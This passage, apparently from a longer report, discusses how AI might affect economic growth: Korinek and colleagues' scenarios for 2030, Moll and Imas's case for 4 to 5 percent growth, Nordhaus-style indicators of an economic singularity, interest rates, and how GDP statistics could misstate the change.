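The AI Futures Project provides the earliest test. If a leading company could dismiss its human researchers in 2027 without slowing its progress, Kokotajlo would have been right about research. Outsiders may find this hard to observe, since a company could keep its staff for other reasons. A better sign would be software becoming many times more efficient while the supply of chips grew at its usual pace.

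Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. If that didn't happen, it would tell us less about who was right than people might expect. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour Erdil by somewhat more than three to two, if Kokotajlo's figure were close to 50 percent. If it did happen, the same person should favour Kokotajlo by at least five to two.

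Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. If AI failed at new Steam games, that would suggest that agency is as hard as he used to think, and would cast doubt on both his date of 2040 and the earlier dates. If AI passed that test but robots still could not fold laundry or assemble a bookcase in an unfamiliar home by 2030, office work might be close to automation while the automation of all labour remained far off. If robots learned such jobs within days, that would be strong evidence against the view that machines will need decades to match the physical skills humans evolved.

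The success rate that Mertens and colleagues project for office work can be checked against what workers find in 2030. A success rate near 97 percent on whole weeks of work, with the machine learning from its mistakes, would mean much more than the same rate on separate tasks. Besiroglu said in 2025 that he would revise his views a good deal if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion a year, but not if it reached $100 billion, which he already expected.

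The case for slow adoption needs a different test, because adoption could be slow even if machines improve as fast as Patel expects. Suppose AI does an entire job, such as processing insurance claims, more cheaply and reliably than the people who now do it. If insurers still employed most of those people five years later, that would strongly support Kapoor and colleagues. If new insurers with almost no staff had taken most of the business by then, institutions would have slowed adoption much less than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

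## Growth forecasts and signs in economic data

Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree enormously about growth. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists forecasts published in 2023 by a bank, a consultancy and a group of economists, which range from 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. Some people at AI companies expect 10 points or more.

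### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how much growth would follow from a given amount of automation, but they don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic.

Their model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent do cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and the rest do everything else. AI affects only the first group. In the middle scenario, called "substantial", AI can help with or take over 30 percent of all human work by 2030, but people use it for only 40 percent of that, or 12 percent of the total. It makes this work 57 percent more productive, which is 0.45 in logarithms. Since labour receives 60 percent of income in the model, productivity across the economy rises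 by roughly

0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than that, because investors respond by adding 14 percent more capital.

| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
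| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that AI played a part in about 1.4 percent of human work in mid-2026. By 2030, that share has to triple in the modest scenario, grow almost ninefold in the substantial one, and grow about 21-fold in the extreme one.

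Even the extreme scenario does not include human-equivalent machines, because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics. They stop at 2030 mainly for that reason. In this scenario, pay outside cognitive work rises by a third because machines cannot replace workers such as roofers and care assistants, who become scarce relative to everything else. If capable robots arrived too, these workers could lose that gain.

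Without robots, growth of 15 percent a year could not last long either. The model's formulas imply that if all cognitive work became free and unlimited, every displaced worker found another job and capital adjusted fully, output per worker would rise about sevenfold and then return to its old growth rate. At the extreme scenario's pace, the economy would complete that rise by the early 2040s.

In another respect, the scenarios may be too cautious. Even in the extreme case, automated research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. In the model, AI raises research spending only by raising GDP, and new ideas don't make AI any better at taking over work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the feedback behind explosive growth in other models, so their extreme scenario is not an upper limit. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives a higher growth rate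 for a similar amount of automation. In its model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, though growth above 30 percent a year requires automating closer to 50 to 70 percent of them.

The results for wages depend heavily on how readily investors supply more capital, which nobody has measured for a change this fast. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital leads investors to supply 3 percent more of it. If investors supplied only 1 percent more, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent higher, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher.

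Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who read a draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively but think growth is extremely unlikely to exceed 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast.

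They advise people to first estimate how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. To grow tenfold in that time, it must grow by 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make it a hundred times as large as today. A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 would take 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

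This is a useful check on anyone who talks about 15 percent growth without thinking about what it means. But it is not evidence that such growth won't happen, since people would find a tenfold richer economy hard to imagine whether or not one was coming.

The main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things to go right together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, and not mostly on things that machines cannot supply.
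- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The list is too demanding in places. In the earlier example of the $50,000 machine, growth reached 13 percent a year with no improvement in technology. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no help from research and with people still doing the manual work. Losing 2 percent of output once lowers growth only in that year, so cyberattacks would have to get worse every year to keep growth down.

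The first two conditions give much stronger reasons for doubt. Firms may adopt AI slowly even if it can already do the work, and weak links can take up most of people's spending. In the substantial scenario, where people use AI for only 40 percent of the work it could affect, growth reaches 5.4 percent, a little above Moll and Imas's baseline.

Moll has bet that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is much safer than the article's claim, since growth of 12 percent would contradict the article without losing Moll any money. But the extreme scenario would put the bet at risk, because its logarithmic growth rate of 15.4 percent equals 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, or a little over 16 percent per person.

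### Whether anyone would buy the output

People who lose their jobs to machines have less to spend, so firms might have nobody to sell to. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that full automation must eventually send a mass-market economy into decline because people who depend on jobs for their income are "the same individuals who buy the products produced".

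This leaves out the owners of the machines. Every dollar customers spend becomes income for either workers or owners. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, an economy that would produce $100 without AI produces $132. Workers as a group receive about $60 either way, while owners' income rises from $40 to about $73. Total demand therefore keeps up with production as long as owners spend the extra $33.

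Owners can spend their income on consumption or on new machines. Imas told Patel that the economy would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to consume and also declined to invest the rest. Trammell's first reaction to the essay was that these conditions were too implausible to be worth discussing, and Imas said that their implausibility was the essay's point. It would be very strange if machines could do almost any job and nobody wanted to build more of them. If owners had all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns on new machines would fall, and Imas expects that owners would then invest less and consume more.

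The reply is more convincing about the long run than about the first few years. Laid-off workers cut their spending at once, but power stations and chip factories take time to plan and build, so an abrupt wave of layoffs could cause a recession before the economy grew richer. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios can't be used to estimate how severe that recession would be, because their model leaves out any effect of lost jobs on demand. Weak demand could also keep growth below 10 percent without making the economy shrink, so Imas can consistently call a collapse implausible and include demand among the five conditions.

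### Nordhaus's tests

If a break in growth were approaching, official statistics might show it. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus published a paper on how to recognise an approaching "economic singularity", in which computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs:

- Capital can easily replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution above 1.
- Productivity growth is rising.
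- Capital's share of income is rising.
- Capital is growing faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- More and more productivity growth escapes the official accounts.

Nordhaus tested whether the singularity was near and found that it was not. Trammell later updated the tests, added a few similar ones, and told Epoch AI that the results were all as flat as before.

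Newer figures are less uniform. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a project by Trammell, Erik Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy, follows 12 indicators for the United States. In July 2026 it rated them as follows:

| Evidence of a break | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
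| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity and in total factor productivity; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The lab simulates how much each indicator would vary by chance if its underlying trend had been flat since 2010, and calls the evidence "strong" if the latest figure is above 95 percent of the simulated values. An indicator that has risen steadily for decades can therefore be rated strong without any recent change, and both of the strong results are of this kind.

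The threshold for mild evidence is 80 percent, so two or three of the 12 indicators would reach it by chance alone. Six have, which is more than chance would usually produce, though the indicators tend to move together. The three direct measures of growth have not moved. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

It dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall as machines replaced people, depending on what the machines cost. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but cheap machines could have the opposite effect. In the earlier worked example, the economy starts with $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. It would need about $6 if it ran entirely on $500,000 machines, but only about $1.30 if it ran entirely on $50,000 machines.

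### Tracing a price down the supply chain

A factory without workers can still depend heavily on labour. Imagine a robot factory that employs nobody. For every dollar of sales, 40 cents goes to its owners and 60 cents pays for parts. The parts maker pays 30 cents of each dollar to its owners and 50 cents to its workers, and spends 20 cents on robots from the factory. If x is the share of a robot's price that ultimately goes to capital, and y is the same share for parts, then

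x = 0.4 + 0.6y and y = 0.3 + 0.2x

The solution is x = 0.66. About a third of the price of each robot still goes to workers, although none of them work at the robot factory.

Economists call x the network-adjusted capital share. Trammell calculates it for real industries from input-output tables like the ones Binder used. A value of 1 would mean that no worker anywhere in the supply chain received any of the price. Trammell says production of such a good would continue even if everyone on Earth died.

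For semiconductors the share is about one half, and Trammell says it always has been. His figure is out of date because the official tables show semiconductors separately only every five years. Electronics as a whole has yearly data, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that the share there is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any American industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century.

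This measure could give more warning than national statistics. If machines took over chip production first and the chips then helped automate everything else, the share for chips would rise before GDP growth did. Trammell adds that the United States may be the wrong place to look, because factories in countries such as Japan are already more automated in many industries.

However, the measure reflects who gets paid, not how much of the work machines do. In Aghion and colleagues' model of steady automation, workers can still receive most of the income after machines have taken over nearly all the tasks. So a supply chain could be nearly ready to run without people when the share is one half. The share can also rise without automation if a firm with few competitors raises its prices.

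### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates depend on what people expect, so they could move years before growth does. Somebody who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and will lend only at a high rate. A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

real rate = impatience + b × expected growth of consumption

where b measures how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and b is 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed this into a test of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. They add that a serious risk of human extinction would raise rates too, since people would see less point in saving. A second force pushes in the same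 direction: if new machines earn very high returns, borrowers will pay more for the money to build them.

Even a modest chance of a transformation should affect the price of long-term bonds. Suppose real rates are 2 percent, and investors see a one-in-five chance that in five years they will jump to 20 percent and stay there. A bond that makes a single payment after ten years should then yield a little over 3 percent.

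The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds as a sign of expected growth, and describes it as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. Investors as a group evidently do not think growth of 30 percent a year within the decade is likely. It is harder to tell whether they give it a small probability, because heavy government borrowing could raise the yield by a similar amount.

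Investors might also be wrong, or might expect a transformation that does not benefit them. A worker who expects AI to take their job has good reason to save more, not less, and if enough workers did so, their saving could hold interest rates down. The test is therefore better evidence of what investors believe than of what will happen.

Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out this link between expected growth and saving. In their extreme scenario, the return on capital after depreciation rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, and they say that including the link could raise the return substantially.

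### Why the signs may come late

Trammell compares Nordhaus's method to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. The method would give the least warning if AI improved itself very rapidly on existing computers before it affected any other industry, because the national accounts would hardly change during the months that mattered most.

A slower transition could be hard to see too. Almost all the differences between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appear after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are increasing (Brown 2026, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*). But Brown adds that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signals. The share of work that people do with AI is a better early sign than GDP, because the scenarios depend on very different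 increases in that share.

Good data do not help much if people have the wrong theory. Trammell gives the example of the Physiocrats, economists in eighteenth-century France who drew up the first known input-output table. Many of them believed that all real wealth came from the land, so they saw the movement of workers into towns and industry as a mistake. Trammell thinks they would have learned more by looking at what was happening in other countries.

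### What GDP could miss

Measured GDP growth could also stay low while the economy changed a great deal, partly because of ordinary bookkeeping. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) describes a case in which Nvidia designs a chip in the United States, pays a foreign firm $10,000 to make it, and sells it abroad for $40,000 to a company that builds servers. An American data centre then buys the finished server for $50,000 per chip. Statisticians add the $50,000 as investment and subtract it as an import. They should also add Nvidia's $30,000 as an export, but the chip was made abroad, so customs officials have no shipment from the United States to record.

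Epoch AI estimates that this has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, and that the gap could approach 2 points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia keeps growing at the same rate. The first figure is well supported, since the US Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed how it treats such sales, while the second only extends a trend. Neither gap is large enough to hide growth of 30 percent a year, but an error of 2 points could hide the difference between the modest and substantial scenarios from Korinek and colleagues for much of the time before 2030.

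The quality of AI output is harder to measure than the number of chips. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) reports an estimate by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the American AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year. Both figures can be right, because better technology was cutting the price of a given amount of AI work almost as fast as the amount was growing. But the growth figure depends mostly on how economists compare new models with old ones. The sector is also less than 1 percent of an economy worth more than $30 trillion, and a 27-fold increase in its adjusted output did not make anyone 27 times better off.

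Trammell's deeper objection is that, even if statisticians measured everything perfectly, real GDP growth would depend on the order in which goods improve as well as on what people have at the beginning and the end.

Suppose people consume only food and concerts. They spend 80 percent of their income on food when they have one unit of it and 50 percent when they have two, however many concerts there are. Two countries each start with one unit of food and one of concerts, and end with two of each. As in the string quartet example, each good's growth counts in proportion to its share of spending at the time.

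| Order of improvement | Average weight on food as it doubles | Average weight on concerts as they double | Measured GDP at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food first | 65% | 50% | 2.2 times the start |
| Concerts first | 65% | 20% | 1.8 times the start |

The countries are identical at the beginning and end, but one has grown by 122 percent and the other by 80 percent. Concerts count for less in the second country because they doubled while people were still spending most of their money on food.

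The order stops mattering only if people divide their spending in the same way however rich they are, and all have the same tastes, which never change. Otherwise, Trammell says, any figure for measured growth can be produced by some path between the same two points. He concludes that real GDP is not really a quantity. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that the work done in moving an object also depends on the path, and physicists still measure it.

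Ho's comparison is fair, and the problem is small over a few ordinary years because spending shares change slowly. It would be much larger if machines made hundreds of goods almost free within a decade and people shifted their spending to new ones. Measured growth from the same transformation might then be 10 percent a year or 50 percent, depending on which goods became cheap first.

Physical measures, such as electricity generation, avoid this difficulty. An economy that doubled its stock of machines every year would need far more electricity, whatever happened to its measured GDP. American electricity generation has recently grown only slightly faster than its historical average rate.
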